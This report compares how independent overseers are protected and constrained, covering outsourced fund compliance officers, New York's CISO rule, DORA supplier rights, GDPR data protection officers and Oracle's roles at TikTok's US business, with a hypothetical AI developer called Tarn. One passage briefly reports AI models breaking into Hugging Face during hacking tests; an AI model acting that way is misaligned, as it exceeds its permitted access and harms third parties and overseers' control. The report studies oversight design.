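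### The 2015 examinations of outsourced officers

Some funds and advisers hire an outside consultant or law firm to provide the officer. New York's rules for financial companies and EU data protection law allow the same for similar posts. The SEC's *Examinations of Advisers and Funds That Outsource Their Chief Compliance Officers* (2015) called outsourced compliance a "growing trend". SEC inspectors had examined nearly 20 advisers and funds whose officers came from unaffiliated companies. An adviser that outsources the post remains responsible for its compliance, as a company does under the US nuclear rule on transporting radioactive material.

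According to the National Law Review's account of the findings, some officers relied on standard questionnaires that did not fit the firm's business, and some knew too little about the business to notice when the answers were wrong or inconsistent. Several compliance manuals came from the officer's own templates and included policies irrelevant to the firm. There were generally few records showing that the officers had carried out their annual reviews.

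Some officers rarely visited the firm, and looked at few documents when they did. The inspectors thought this made the officers less visible to staff and limited their authority to improve compliance. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Exam Staff Shares Observations on Outsourced Chief Compliance Officers* adds that an officer who served many firms might lack the resources to serve them all properly, particularly if the firms had different businesses and were far apart.

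The better officers were in regular contact with the firm, often in person, and had good access to its records. According to Venable's *Fund Forum* (2016), they could obtain the records for their annual review independently. An officer who receives only the files a manager has selected may never learn about a trade the manager wants to hide.

The sample was small and had no comparison group of officers who worked for the firms themselves. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises fund companies, points out that the same problems can arise in any compliance programme. The sample also combined funds' compliance officers with advisers' compliance officers, who are appointed under a companion rule that lacks Rule 38a-1's protections on pay and removal. The findings therefore show how outsourcing can go wrong, but not how often it does or how much the board's protection helps.

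### The Northern Lights case

The Northern Lights Fund Trust and the Northern Lights Variable Trust let advisers launch mutual funds without the cost of setting up a separate fund family. JD Supra's *SEC Targets Another Fund Board in Recent Enforcement Case* calls such trusts "administrator-sponsored". In 2009 and 2010 they had up to 71 funds, most run by advisers with no connection to each other. One board of five trustees oversaw all the funds. The board approved 113 contracts with advisers and 32 with sub-advisers at 15 meetings, an average of nearly ten per meeting.

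Gemini Fund Services was the trusts' administrator, and Northern Lights Compliance Services provided their chief compliance officer. The SEC's order calls the compliance firm "an affiliate" of Gemini, meaning that the two were linked by ownership or control, and says it had served the trusts since they began. Both companies had offices in Omaha, Nebraska, and Hauppauge, New York. Northern Lights Fund Trust's *Registration Statement Under the Securities Act of 1933* (2009) lists the trust's head office at the same Hauppauge address where Gemini's general counsel worked.

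Rule 38a-1 required the compliance officer to oversee the administrator, so the firm had to assess a company in its own group. The rule did not forbid this arrangement, since the SEC had expected administrators to employ some compliance officers directly.

The case came out of an SEC examination of the trusts and ended in a settlement on 2 May 2013. Mondaq's *SEC Settles With Service Providers and Trustees of Two Mutual Fund Trusts* explains how the compliance failure occurred:

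1. Under the trusts' own policy, the trustees had to receive each new adviser's compliance manual or a summary of it. A summary had to explain the main features and how the adviser dealt with its most serious risks.
2. The compliance firm instead gave them a short written statement that the manuals were "sufficient and in use".
3. At the board meeting, someone from the firm told the trustees that the adviser's procedures were adequate.
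4. The trustees approved the procedures on that basis.

The SEC found that these assurances were not an adequate summary. The trustees received the officer's conclusion but not the information they needed to question it. Four of the five trustees were independent, according to *SEC Settles Suit for Misleading Advisory Contract Approval Disclosure* by Levin, Freese and colleagues. That share is higher than the 75 per cent the SEC once tried to require, but it did not make the board more demanding.

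| Party | What the SEC found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance firm | It gave the trustees brief assurances in place of manuals or proper summaries | $50,000 penalty |
| Trustees | They relied on those assurances, and approved minutes with untrue or misleading statements about how they had assessed advisers' contracts | An order not to commit further violations, but no financial penalty |
| Gemini | Some shareholder reports left out the required account of the trustees' reasoning, and it failed to ensure that some funds kept the material the trustees had considered | $50,000 penalty |

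All three also agreed to hire an independent compliance consultant. The two companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The compliance firm's affiliation with Gemini probably does not explain its treatment of the advisers' manuals, because most of the advisers were unaffiliated. The number of contracts is a more likely explanation. The affiliation matters more for Gemini's own failures. In one shareholder report, Gemini wrote that the trustees had compared the fund's fees with those of similar funds, although the adviser had given them no such comparison. Other reports implied that fees were not much higher than the average for similar funds, when they were about double the average or more. Gemini also threw away some of the material that the trustees had considered, or returned it to advisers who were worried about confidentiality.

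An officer from an unrelated firm might also have missed these faults, but would have had less reason to overlook them. The ban on undue influence did not name administrators. It would have covered pressure from Gemini only if Gemini was acting under the direction of the trusts' officers, trustees or another party on the list. Tarn would face a similar conflict if its cloud provider offered to supply a compliance officer through a sister company. Tarn's board could ask who owned the officer's firm before approving the appointment, and could have someone else review the cloud provider.

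### The officer's personal liability

The respondents in the Northern Lights case were two companies and five trustees, none of them an individual compliance officer. The SEC has charged individual officers in other cases. Its commissioners disagreed over some of its 2015 settlements under the companion rule for advisers. Commissioner Daniel Gallagher dissented and published his reasons on 18 June. According to Morgan Lewis, Commissioner Luis Aguilar published a statement on 29 June defending the SEC's position and maintaining that the agency supported compliance officers despite the charges.

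Personal liability gives a compliance officer a reason to resist an employer who wants to hide a problem. An officer who could be fined or barred from the industry can tell a manager that signing a false report is too risky for them personally. Personal liability also discourages officers from taking on more firms than they can supervise. Fining a company may have less effect. The compliance firm's $50,000 penalty came to about $700 for each of the 71 funds, which a business could treat as an ordinary cost.

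However, compliance officers often depend on people they do not control. A fund's officer has to oversee a transfer agent at another company, perhaps with a budget that the adviser sets. Capable people may turn down a job in which they could be punished for someone else's misconduct, especially if they can earn as much by advising the same firms from outside. Those who accept may write vaguer procedures, because these are harder to violate. They may also hesitate to report a fault that they should have found earlier. If Tarn's officer discovered that a test environment had been open to the internet for six months, the officer might delay reporting it for fear of a personal fine.

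The strength of each argument depends on what the officer is liable for. An officer can always avoid lying to the board or certifying a review that never took place, so liability for such conduct should not deter many honest candidates. The complaint against the Northern Lights compliance firm concerned conduct of this kind, because the firm controlled what it gave the trustees. Liability for failing to prevent a supplier's violation is much harder to justify if the officer had no right to inspect the supplier and no power to suspend it.

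## Bank security chiefs and data protection officers

Under Rule 38a-1, a supplier may employ a mutual fund's compliance officer, but only the fund's board can remove that officer. New York lets banks and insurers use a supplier's employee as their chief information security officer, but without any similar protection from removal. In the EU, financial supervisors can inspect banks' most important technology suppliers directly. EU data protection law also provides for a data protection officer, whom managers may not instruct or punish but who cannot order anyone to stop work.

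### New York's rule on CISOs

The New York State Department of Financial Services applies its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, to companies that need a licence or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. The rule took effect in 2017, and the department's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) substantially rewrote it. All but the smallest of these companies must name a chief information security officer (CISO).

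The CISO can work for the company, for an affiliate (a company under the same control) or for an outside supplier. The rule does not ask for a special reason or for the department's permission. A company that uses someone else's employee must do three things:

- remain responsible for complying with the rule
- name a senior member of its own staff to direct and oversee the supplier
- require the supplier or affiliate to run a security programme that protects the company as the rule demands

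The rule does not specify which post the senior person must hold or what they must know about security. A finance director would qualify, and could check that the supplier was delivering what the company paid for, but might not know whether the CISO had tested the company's defences properly. Microsoft's digital escorts had the same difficulty judging the work of the engineers they supervised. On a literal reading, a company whose CISO works for an affiliate may not need to name a senior person, because the duty is to oversee a "third-party service provider", a term that excludes affiliates under the rule.

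The rule defines the CISO as the person responsible for "overseeing and implementing" the security programme, so the first and second lines overlap in that role. The CISO can also approve exceptions. For example, if a company decides it cannot feasibly encrypt stored data, the CISO may accept other protections in writing and must review them at least once a year. The same person tells the board how well the programme is working.

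Larger companies, broadly those with more than 2,000 employees or $1 billion in annual revenue including affiliates, must also have independent audits. The auditors may be internal or external, but must be free from influence by the company and its owners, managers and employees. This definition of independence does not mention influence by a supplier that employs the company's CISO.

### What reaches the board in New York

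The CISO must write to the board at least once a year about the company's main cybersecurity risks, any serious incidents and the programme's overall effectiveness. Since the 2023 amendment, the report must also include plans for fixing serious weaknesses. The CISO must report urgent matters promptly but can take them to senior officers instead of the board, so directors may not hear about a serious incident until an executive decides to tell them.

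Directors must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with help from advisers if necessary, and must confirm that managers have given the security programme enough resources. This check gives the CISO some protection against a manager who wants to cut the security budget.

By 15 April each year, the CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive must both sign a statement to the department certifying that the company materially complied with the rule in the previous year or admitting that it did not. An admission must identify each section the company failed to follow and either give a timetable for fixing the failures or confirm that the company has fixed them. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

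A CISO who works for a supplier and signs this statement is vouching for another company, so they have good reason to insist on seeing evidence. But if the fault is the supplier's, the CISO also has a reason to call it immaterial. The executive's signature helps because the executive has no such loyalty to the supplier.

The rule leaves the CISO's position insecure in other ways. It does not specify who must approve the CISO's appointment, dismissal or pay, and its section on the CISO does not prohibit other duties that conflict with the role. A supplier could replace a CISO whose reports annoy the client. The client's managers could also end the contract and hire a supplier that causes them less trouble with the board.

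### The October 2025 guidance on suppliers

On 21 October 2025 the New York Department of Financial Services issued guidance on managing suppliers. It had noticed companies outsourcing critical compliance duties without proper oversight and verification, according to Insurance Journal's *NY Insurance Regulator Warns of Cyber Threats From Third-Party Service Providers* (2025). The department wants directors and senior officers to know enough to offer a "credible challenge" to managers' cybersecurity decisions. The guidance creates no new requirements, but the department says it will consider poor supplier management in examinations and enforcement cases.

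Inside Privacy's *NYDFS Publishes Industry Guidance on Managing Cyber Risks*, a summary by Covington lawyers, sets out the practical advice. Before hiring a supplier, a company should consider how much access the supplier will have, how often anyone tests its security and how it oversees its own subcontractors. Contracts should cover where the supplier may keep data, when it must report an incident and, where relevant, whether it may use the data to train AI. The company should later confirm that the supplier has fixed any weaknesses and escalate those that remain. When the contract ends, the company should cut off the supplier's access and review the risks a final time.

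The department considers suppliers with privileged access, such as outsourced IT services and help desks, a greater risk. Privileged access lets them do security-related work that ordinary users cannot. A firm that supplies a CISO may need similar access, which would put it among the suppliers that the company should watch most closely.

The rule also requires companies to tell the department about certain serious incidents, including those at suppliers, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Companies need policies on checking suppliers before hiring them and periodically afterwards, along with guidelines on contract terms such as encryption and notice of incidents. But the rule does not guarantee companies a right to inspect a supplier, so under it Tarn's overseer could see a cloud provider's maintenance logs only if Tarn had negotiated access to them.

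### The independent control function under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. Under DORA, a firm's board or equivalent body is ultimately responsible for technology risk. It also approves the plans for technology audits and sets the budget for keeping systems resilient.

All but the smallest firms must give responsibility for "managing and overseeing" technology risk to a control function with "an appropriate level of independence". They must also keep risk management, control and internal audit suitably separate, using the three lines model or a similar one. The control function is therefore roughly a second line in that model, and a team that also ran the firewalls would probably not be independent enough. The articles on governance and risk management do not define "appropriate"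 or protect the pay or tenure of the person in charge.

DORA also requires firms to create a role to monitor their contracts with technology suppliers, or to make a senior manager responsible for the risk, so each firm has a designated person to ask about those suppliers. Anthropic has not publicly answered Representative Casar's question about who was responsible for reviewing the network logs from Irregular's tests.

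A financial firm may hire an affiliate or outside company to verify that it is meeting DORA's requirements, but "remains fully responsible" for the verification. It is also fully responsible for its legal obligations when it relies on technology suppliers to run its business. A bank could therefore hire a consultancy to check its cloud security, but would still be responsible if the consultancy missed a fault. Hiring the cloud provider to do this check would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for independence.

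### Audit and exit rights in cloud contracts

DORA gives customers much stronger rights over suppliers than New York's rule does. The location requirement in the table applies to all technology contracts, while the other terms apply only to services that support a critical or important function.

| What the contract must provide | How an overseer could use it |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the firm, someone it appoints or its regulator | Examine the provider's evidence directly instead of relying on a report that the provider commissioned |
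| Cooperation with on-site inspections, and copies of important documents | Compare records from the site with what the provider has claimed |
| The countries or regions where the provider and its subcontractors will work and keep data, with notice of any change | Question an arrangement such as Microsoft's use of engineers in China before it begins |
| Notice of developments that might seriously affect the service | Investigate before a problem causes an outage |
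| A transition period if the contract ends | Move the work elsewhere while the provider keeps the service running |

If exercising the right of inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and provider may agree on another form of assurance. Customers of a large cloud provider share buildings and equipment, so a bank may often have to accept an outside auditor's report instead.

Several banks can also arrange a joint audit. EIOPA's *DORA 252 3392*, an answer from the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, requires each firm to keep the right to request changes to the audit terms and the right to conduct its own audit. The firm's board is still responsible for approving the auditor and the scope and frequency of the audit. For technically complex services, the firm must verify that the auditors have suitable skills, which should keep it from using auditors as poorly prepared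 as Microsoft's escorts.

Firms must be able to end a contract if the provider seriously breaches it, shows weaknesses in managing technology risk, or prevents regulators from supervising the firm effectively. For critical or important functions, they also need tested plans for moving the work to another provider or bringing it in-house without disrupting their business. Before signing, they must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace.

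Tarn's threat to leave its cloud provider is weak because leaving would halt its training runs. An exit plan would make the threat more believable if another company had enough suitable computers available. A bank moving its payment records may find such a company, but an AI developer that needs a very large number of specialised chips might not, even with a careful plan.

### EU supervision of cloud providers

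Because even a large bank is only one of Amazon's many customers, DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists them as the European Banking Authority, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Before designating a supplier, the authorities have to consider how much damage its failure would cause, how important its customers are and how easily those customers could replace it.

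The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology providers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they began with the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires financial firms to keep. They designated 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

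One of the three authorities serves as Lead Overseer for each designated supplier. The choice depends on which type of financial firm accounts for the most assets among the supplier's customers. SureCloud, a company that sells compliance software, says the Lead Overseer can demand information, conduct investigations and inspect sites. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using a designated supplier's service until the supplier deals with the risks the Lead Overseer has identified. Such an order may harm the firms as much as the supplier.

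In a case submitted in January 2026, after the designations, a telecoms and IT company had questioned whether DORA's contract terms applied to it, because it was already subject to NIS2, the EU's broader cybersecurity law. EIOPA's *3501* (2026) replies that financial firms must still obtain the terms, which should help banks in negotiations. But neither this answer nor the announcement of the list reports an inspection of a cloud provider, so there is little evidence yet on whether direct supervision finds faults that customers would miss.

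Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hold the weights of Anthropic's Claude models, but the Lead Overseers are meant to protect the financial system. An overseer could inspect an Amazon data centre without checking whether the AI models stored there are safe from theft. Still, a supervisor who can examine a supplier on behalf of all its customers would have been useful when Irregular was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

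### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records. Articles 37 to 39 set out the officer's position.

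Article 37 allows the officer to be an employee or to work under a service contract. Either way, the officer needs expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. A group of companies may share one officer if every site can easily reach them.

Article 38 contains most of the protections. The company must involve the officer promptly in data protection matters and provide the necessary resources and access to data and operations. Nobody may tell the officer how to perform the role's tasks, and neither a controller nor a processor may dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties if they do not create a conflict of interests.

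Under Article 39, the officer advises the company and its staff, monitors whether they comply with the law, and cooperates with the regulator. The officer also gives advice when the company assesses the risks of a new use of data. None of the three articles lets the officer halt the use of data, even if it is clearly illegal.

A company may not dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job, but it may do so for other reasons. German law is stricter and allows dismissal only for a compelling reason, according to Mondaq's *ECJ Strengthens Position of Data Protection Officers*. An outside officer is probably easier to remove in practice, because a company that wants a more agreeable one can let a one-year contract expire, and it would be difficult to prove that the officer's findings were the reason.

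### The X-FAB test for conflicts of interest

The leading case on conflicts of interest concerns X-FAB Dresden, a German company. One of its employees chaired the works council, which represents staff in dealings with management. According to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023), he was also vice-chair of a central council for three companies in the group. From June 2015 he also served as data protection officer, and each company appointed him separately. X-FAB later removed him from that role because it thought the posts conflicted, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 9 February 2023, C-453/21, X-FAB*.

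Germany's Federal Labour Court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had to decide what counts as a conflict and whether Germany could restrict dismissals more tightly than the GDPR does. The CJEU ruled in its *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2023) that a conflict exists if an officer's other duties would lead them to determine the purposes and means of processing personal data, whether the controller or its processors do the processing.

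It is not obvious whether a works council chair meets that description. The chair does not run the company's databases, but a works council may decide what staff data to request and what to use it for. The CJEU left the question to the German judges, who had to consider "all the relevant circumstances", including how the company was organised, according to Hunton's *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role*. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court decided that the two posts were typically incompatible. The CJEU also accepted stricter national limits on dismissing data protection officers, provided those limits do not keep an officer with a conflict of interest in the post.

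Matheson's *Two Hats Many Clashes* traces the test to earlier guidance from the EU's data protection regulators and notes that several national authorities had reached similar conclusions.

If Tarn applied the same test to security, its CISO would fail because the CISO chose the sign-in system and decides who gets administrator rights. A compliance officer who only interprets the rules and checks the records would pass. An officer who makes no decisions about Tarn's systems but receives a bonus from the testing firm might also pass, because the test is mainly about who makes decisions. Someone with a purely financial conflict would fail only if a judge gave that conflict enough weight among the other circumstances.

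### The 2022 Berlin fine

In September 2022, about five months before the X-FAB judgment, Berlin's data protection regulator announced a €525,000 fine against a company in an e-commerce group. The company's data protection officer was also managing director of two other companies in the group, which provided customer service and carried out orders. According to the regulator's press release, *Interessenkonflikt des betrieblichen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (BlnBDI, 2022), both companies processed personal data for the company he was supposed to oversee.

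If a customer had complained that someone in the call centre had looked up her address without good reason, the data protection officer would have had to ask whether the service company gave its staff too much access. But he was also the service company's managing director, responsible for how much access staff had and for the cost of restricting it. If he had found against the service company, he would have had to report his own failure to one of his customers.

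The case took more than one step:

1. In 2021 the regulator issued a formal warning.
2. In 2022 it checked again and found that the man still held all the posts.
3. It imposed the fine, although the company had ended the conflict while the proceedings were under way.

In setting the amount, the regulator considered the group's annual revenue of hundreds of millions of euros and the large number of staff and customers who relied on the officer. It also found that the company had deliberately kept him in the post for almost a year after the warning. It reduced the fine because the company had cooperated extensively and corrected the violation. The fine was not yet final when the regulator announced it.

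It was nonetheless a large penalty by Berlin's standards. DataGuidance reports that the regulator's fines for 2022 totaled €716,575, and this one made up nearly three-quarters of that. The press release does not mention a data leak or a complaint that the officer had ignored. The regulator punished the conflict itself, so it did not have to wait for the officer to overlook something.

Under X-FAB, the company would probably have failed if it had argued that a processor only follows the controller's instructions and its managing director therefore does not determine the purposes of the processing. The CJEU's test includes processing by a processor, and someone who runs a call centre makes many decisions about how its staff handle records.

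Under New York's rule, a CISO may work for an affiliate and run the programme they oversee, so the Berlin officer's combination of posts would not by itself break the section on CISOs. DORA is closer to the GDPR because it requires firms to have an independent control function and to assess conflicts of interest before they sign a technology contract.

The Berlin company was not unusual. Mondaq's *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats but Not All* reports that a 2023 EU-wide review found conflicts of interest from various sources at a surprising number of companies. It adds that Norway's regulator closely followed the X-FAB reasoning when it imposed a 4 million kroner fine.

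### Independence without the power to stop work

A data protection officer can refuse to change an unwelcome opinion, take it directly to the chief executive and explain it to the regulator. Managers can disagree, but ignoring a written warning is risky. The regulator can order the company to stop processing data, temporarily or permanently, and the warning may later help show that managers knew about the problem. Similarly, the Berlin company's decision to keep its officer after an official warning counted against it.

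This kind of pressure is slow. The Berlin conflict continued after a formal warning and ended only during proceedings for a fine. At OpenAI, hacking tests resumed on 7 July 2026 and the models began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. An officer who could only give advice, even a well-protected one, would have struggled to learn about the message board and persuade managers to stop the tests within those four days.

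Advice is more useful when there is time to act on it. Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on the platforms that its vendors' workers used. An independent officer with access to the system settings would have helped mainly by checking them, and would have had many chances to notice the problem. A report to the chief executive would probably have been enough to get the filters switched on, since nobody at Anthropic seems to have wanted them off.

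A data protection officer has the expertise and protection to make a sound judgement, but has to convince someone else to act on it. Microsoft's digital escorts, by contrast, could stop work themselves but often didn't know enough to use that power well.

Giving the officer the power to stop work would help in a fast-moving incident, but it could weaken the officer's independence. An officer who repeatedly halts work and sets the conditions for restarting it will gradually become one of the people who decide how the work is done. That is close to the conflict the CJEU described in X-FAB. Tarn could reduce this problem by letting its officer suspend the testers' shared login while leaving the engineers to design the replacement. The officer would then check the new system without having helped to build it.

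## TikTok's US business, where the cloud host is also the security auditor

The Berlin data protection officer managed two companies he was supposed to check. Oracle, an American cloud company, has a similar mix of roles at the video app TikTok. Oracle stores US users' data, checks the security of TikTok's US business and owns 15 per cent of that business.

The US government wanted somebody to watch TikTok because its owner, ByteDance, was based in China. Officials feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect data on the app's 170 million American users or to influence which videos they saw. Oracle was an attractive overseer because ByteDance did not control it, but that alone did not make Oracle independent of TikTok's US business.

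### The case for using the host

An outside auditor can read an app's source code, the instructions programmers write, but may struggle to confirm that the app on people's phones came from the same code. Oracle can confirm this because it builds TikTok's app itself. TikTok's *Facts Matter* (2025) explains that Oracle's analysts inspect the code at a secure site in Maryland, and Oracle's systems then turn it into the finished app. In slides about the plan, TikTok said that code would not run in the secure environment unless it had passed Oracle's review.

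Oracle therefore has the evidence and a practical way to stop work. If ByteDance sends an update that Oracle has not reviewed, Oracle can block it without having to persuade a manager.

Oracle also has engineers who can read the code, which Microsoft's digital escorts often could not do. If it hid a Chinese intrusion, it would risk losing government business as well as TikTok's. The Sun Journal describes the company that would monitor the code as a Defense Department contractor.

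### The draft agreement of August 2022

In 2021 and 2022, TikTok negotiated with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. TikTok's final proposal, a draft national security agreement dated 23 August 2022, appears in the *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from the company's later U.S. Supreme Court case.

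The draft put the sensitive work in a separate American unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS). TikTok would still own the unit, but several terms limited the owner's influence:

- USDS's senior managers had to be US citizens living in the country and could hold no post at ByteDance. The CFIUS agencies could interview each candidate and block the appointment.
- USDS's board had the final say on those managers' pay, though it had to consult its parent company, TikTok Inc.
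- TikTok Inc. could set limits on the unit's budget, but USDS's board had to confirm that they left enough money for its work.
- The chair of USDS also sat on TikTok Inc.'s board. That board needed the chair's vote for any decision about Oracle's role under the agreement or about compliance with it.
- The chair had to put US national security, as the agencies defined it, ahead of TikTok Inc.'s interests.

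These terms resemble the agreements for foreign-owned defence contractors but give managers more protection over pay. ByteDance kept some influence, since it could choose a departing chair's replacement from the remaining security directors, though the agencies could object.

Oracle would inspect the source code, including the algorithm that recommends videos to each user. Outside auditors would then verify that TikTok was keeping its other promises, according to *Five Takeaways From the TikTok Deal* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy institute. The auditors and USDS's board would answer to CFIUS. In some circumstances, the government could also order TikTok to shut down its US service, a power TikTok called a "kill switch".

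### Why the government rejected the draft

The government had two objections that no overseer could have resolved. ByteDance would still receive some data on American users, such as anything they had made public and certain encrypted information used to route traffic. It could also still exert control over the US service, whose code its engineers helped write.

Officials also did not trust ByteDance or USDS to comply in good faith, and thought the government lacked the visibility and resources to monitor them. The government would have had to rely heavily on Oracle. According to a letter from Senator Ed Markey (2026) to TikTok's US business, a Justice Department official told the court that TikTok had an estimated two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a review to take three years.

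TikTok wrote in 2025 that more than 100 analysts were reviewing its platform at five sites. For 100 people to review two billion lines of code in three years, each would have to review nearly 27,000 lines every working day. The analysts must rely on software for much of the review, and ByteDance would keep changing the code while they worked.

The same official raised another problem, which more staff would not have solved. A reviewer can find an instruction that promotes some videos over others but may be unable to tell whether its purpose is commercial or political. The official concluded that source-code review could not settle this.

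A Treasury official told TikTok that ByteDance would have to divest and would have to move the source code out of China, according to Fortune (2024). TikTok nevertheless carried out parts of the plan voluntarily, under the name Project Texas. In its court petition, TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the project.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of the US app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. It also ruled out any "operational relationship" between the US business and ByteDance, including cooperation over the recommendation algorithm. The president was to decide whether a sale met these conditions. President Trump put off enforcing the law while he sought a deal, and in September 2025 he declared that a proposed joint venture qualified.

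### The joint venture of January 2026

The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the new company largely follows Project Texas and differs mainly in who owns it. TikTok had owned all of USDS. ByteDance now has 19.9 per cent of the joint venture, while Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX have 15 per cent each. Eight other investors own the rest.

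Some of these investors also have connections to ByteDance. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold 30.1 per cent of the company, according to a memo described in Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025). They and ByteDance would together hold half the company. A dispute that hurt ByteDance could therefore cost these investors money too.

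ByteDance also remains an important supplier. It licenses its algorithm to the joint venture, which retrains it on US users' data. Duffy (2026) reports in *A spin-off deal saved TikTok's US future* that TikTok's global business, which ByteDance controls, still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States. FDD (2026), a think tank critical of the deal, argues that ByteDance's control of the source code may still let it manipulate what users see.

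The joint venture named its leaders in a founding statement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The seven directors include TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, and an Oracle executive, Kenneth Glueck. Raul Fernandez, who runs the technology company DXC, chairs the security committee and is the only director the statement calls independent. The only other committee member it names is David Scott of MGX. Under the terms in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), ByteDance has no seat on this committee.

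The board appointed Adam Presser as chief executive. Will Farrell became chief security officer and oversees the privacy and cybersecurity programme. Both had worked for TikTok and USDS. The statement does not specify who appointed Farrell, who can dismiss him or who sets his pay. Under the 2022 draft, the CFIUS agencies could have gained a say over the post by adding it to the list of senior managers. Public accounts of the new deal do not mention a similar power.

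### What Oracle audits

Oracle is the joint venture's "trusted security partner", but official descriptions of that job differ. According to an internal memo quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Oracle is responsible for auditing compliance with the deal's National Security Terms. The White House promised that Oracle would "independently monitor" all US operations. According to the founding statement, the joint venture itself reviews the source code, with Oracle's help.

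If Oracle helps review the code and then audits the review, it is partly checking its own work. The same problem could arise with the algorithm. President Trump's executive order (White House, 2025) has the security partners both retrain and monitor the algorithm, while the founding statement assigns the retraining to the joint venture.

In May 2026, Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle to ask whether its employees would review code, audit the joint venture's review, or both. He also asked for the contracts, and for answers by 18 June. He wrote that Oracle had already refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing.

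### Who audits Oracle

Outside cybersecurity experts are supposed to audit and certify the joint venture's security programme, including against NIST's SP 800-53 controls. The joint venture has since obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, according to Social Media Today. An auditor could confirm that the joint venture's code review procedure is sound without testing whether Oracle's analysts would notice a harmful instruction. The founding statement does not name the auditors or indicate whether they examine Oracle's own audits.

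Project Texas had a more direct check. TikTok gave "independent security inspectors" access to the same code as Oracle, so they could have found something that Oracle had missed. One inspector, the data services company HaystackID, publicly praised USDS for its openness and said its own work affirmed that USDS was taking the necessary steps to protect users' data. HaystackID may have been right, but an inspector that has praised its client in public will find it awkward to report a serious fault later. The founding statement does not mention whether the inspectors have continued their work.

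The government could also check Oracle. The attorney general represents the government under the agreement behind the deal, according to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee. However, the law does not require the parties to publish their terms, as PolitiFact notes, so outsiders cannot tell what the attorney general may inspect. The government may also have a financial interest in the deal. In March 2026, Sen. Mark Warner raised concerns about a reported $10 billion payment to the Treasury, which leads CFIUS (*Warner Demands Answers on $10 Billion TikTok Deal*).

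Congress has asked questions but appears to have published no findings as of late November 2026. In July, Rozen (2026) reported in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* that Farrell would appear before a House committee on 15 September. In *The Information*, a summary of reporting by the news site of that name, the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that the company unexpectedly withdrew from an event in August at which Farrell was due to speak. The dates differ, so it is unclear whether these are the same appearance. TikTok representatives are now due at a public roundtable on 15 December.

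### Where Oracle's roles conflict

Oracle's independence depends on whose work it is checking.

| What needs checking | Who does the work | Oracle's position |
|---|---|---|
| Code and updates from ByteDance | ByteDance | Checks another company's work, but profits if the app does well |
| Retraining of the algorithm | The joint venture, according to its founding statement | Checks a company that it partly owns and helps to govern |
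| The cloud that holds users' data | Oracle | Checks its own work |

Oracle has good reasons to keep ByteDance out, but they are weaker once something has gone wrong. Oracle would share the blame for a Chinese intrusion, and the 2024 law penalises companies that host an app under a foreign adversary's control. If Oracle discovered that ByteDance could still steer the algorithm, however, reporting it might cast doubt on the legality of Oracle's hosting, and Oracle could lose a large customer. If the news took $1 billion off the joint venture's value, Oracle's 15% stake would lose $150 million.

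Under the 2022 draft, Oracle was already set to oversee the security of a business that was also its cloud customer. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) describes years of joint work on Project Texas that cost billions of dollars. But Oracle owned no part of USDS. The 2026 deal made the US business more independent of ByteDance by selling most of it to other investors. Oracle was one of them, so it became less independent of the business it oversees.

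Markey's letter to the joint venture describes a hypothetical case in which ByteDance sends an urgent security update with a harmful change to the algorithm hidden inside it. The joint venture could release the update at once, or leave users exposed to a known flaw while someone examines the code. This choice would be difficult even for an overseer with no stake in the app. Oracle would also have two reasons to approve the update quickly, its shares and the risk of a break-in on its own servers.

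There is no public evidence that Oracle has approved an unsafe update or hidden a fault. In PBS's *National security experts argue U.S. TikTok deal falls short*, a critic complained of earlier activity "outside of normal channels" that happened "under Oracle's watch". Supporters of the deal told PBS that it adds several layers of oversight and applies strict government standards that no other social media company has to meet. Their argument is weaker because none of those layers clearly covers Oracle.

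Tarn could reasonably ask its cloud provider to inspect software from the labelling vendor and block anything suspicious. The provider would have the skill and access to do this, and little reason to protect the vendor. But Tarn would need someone else to find out whether the provider's own engineers had copied the model weights.

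## What pledges, laws and draft standards ask of AI developers

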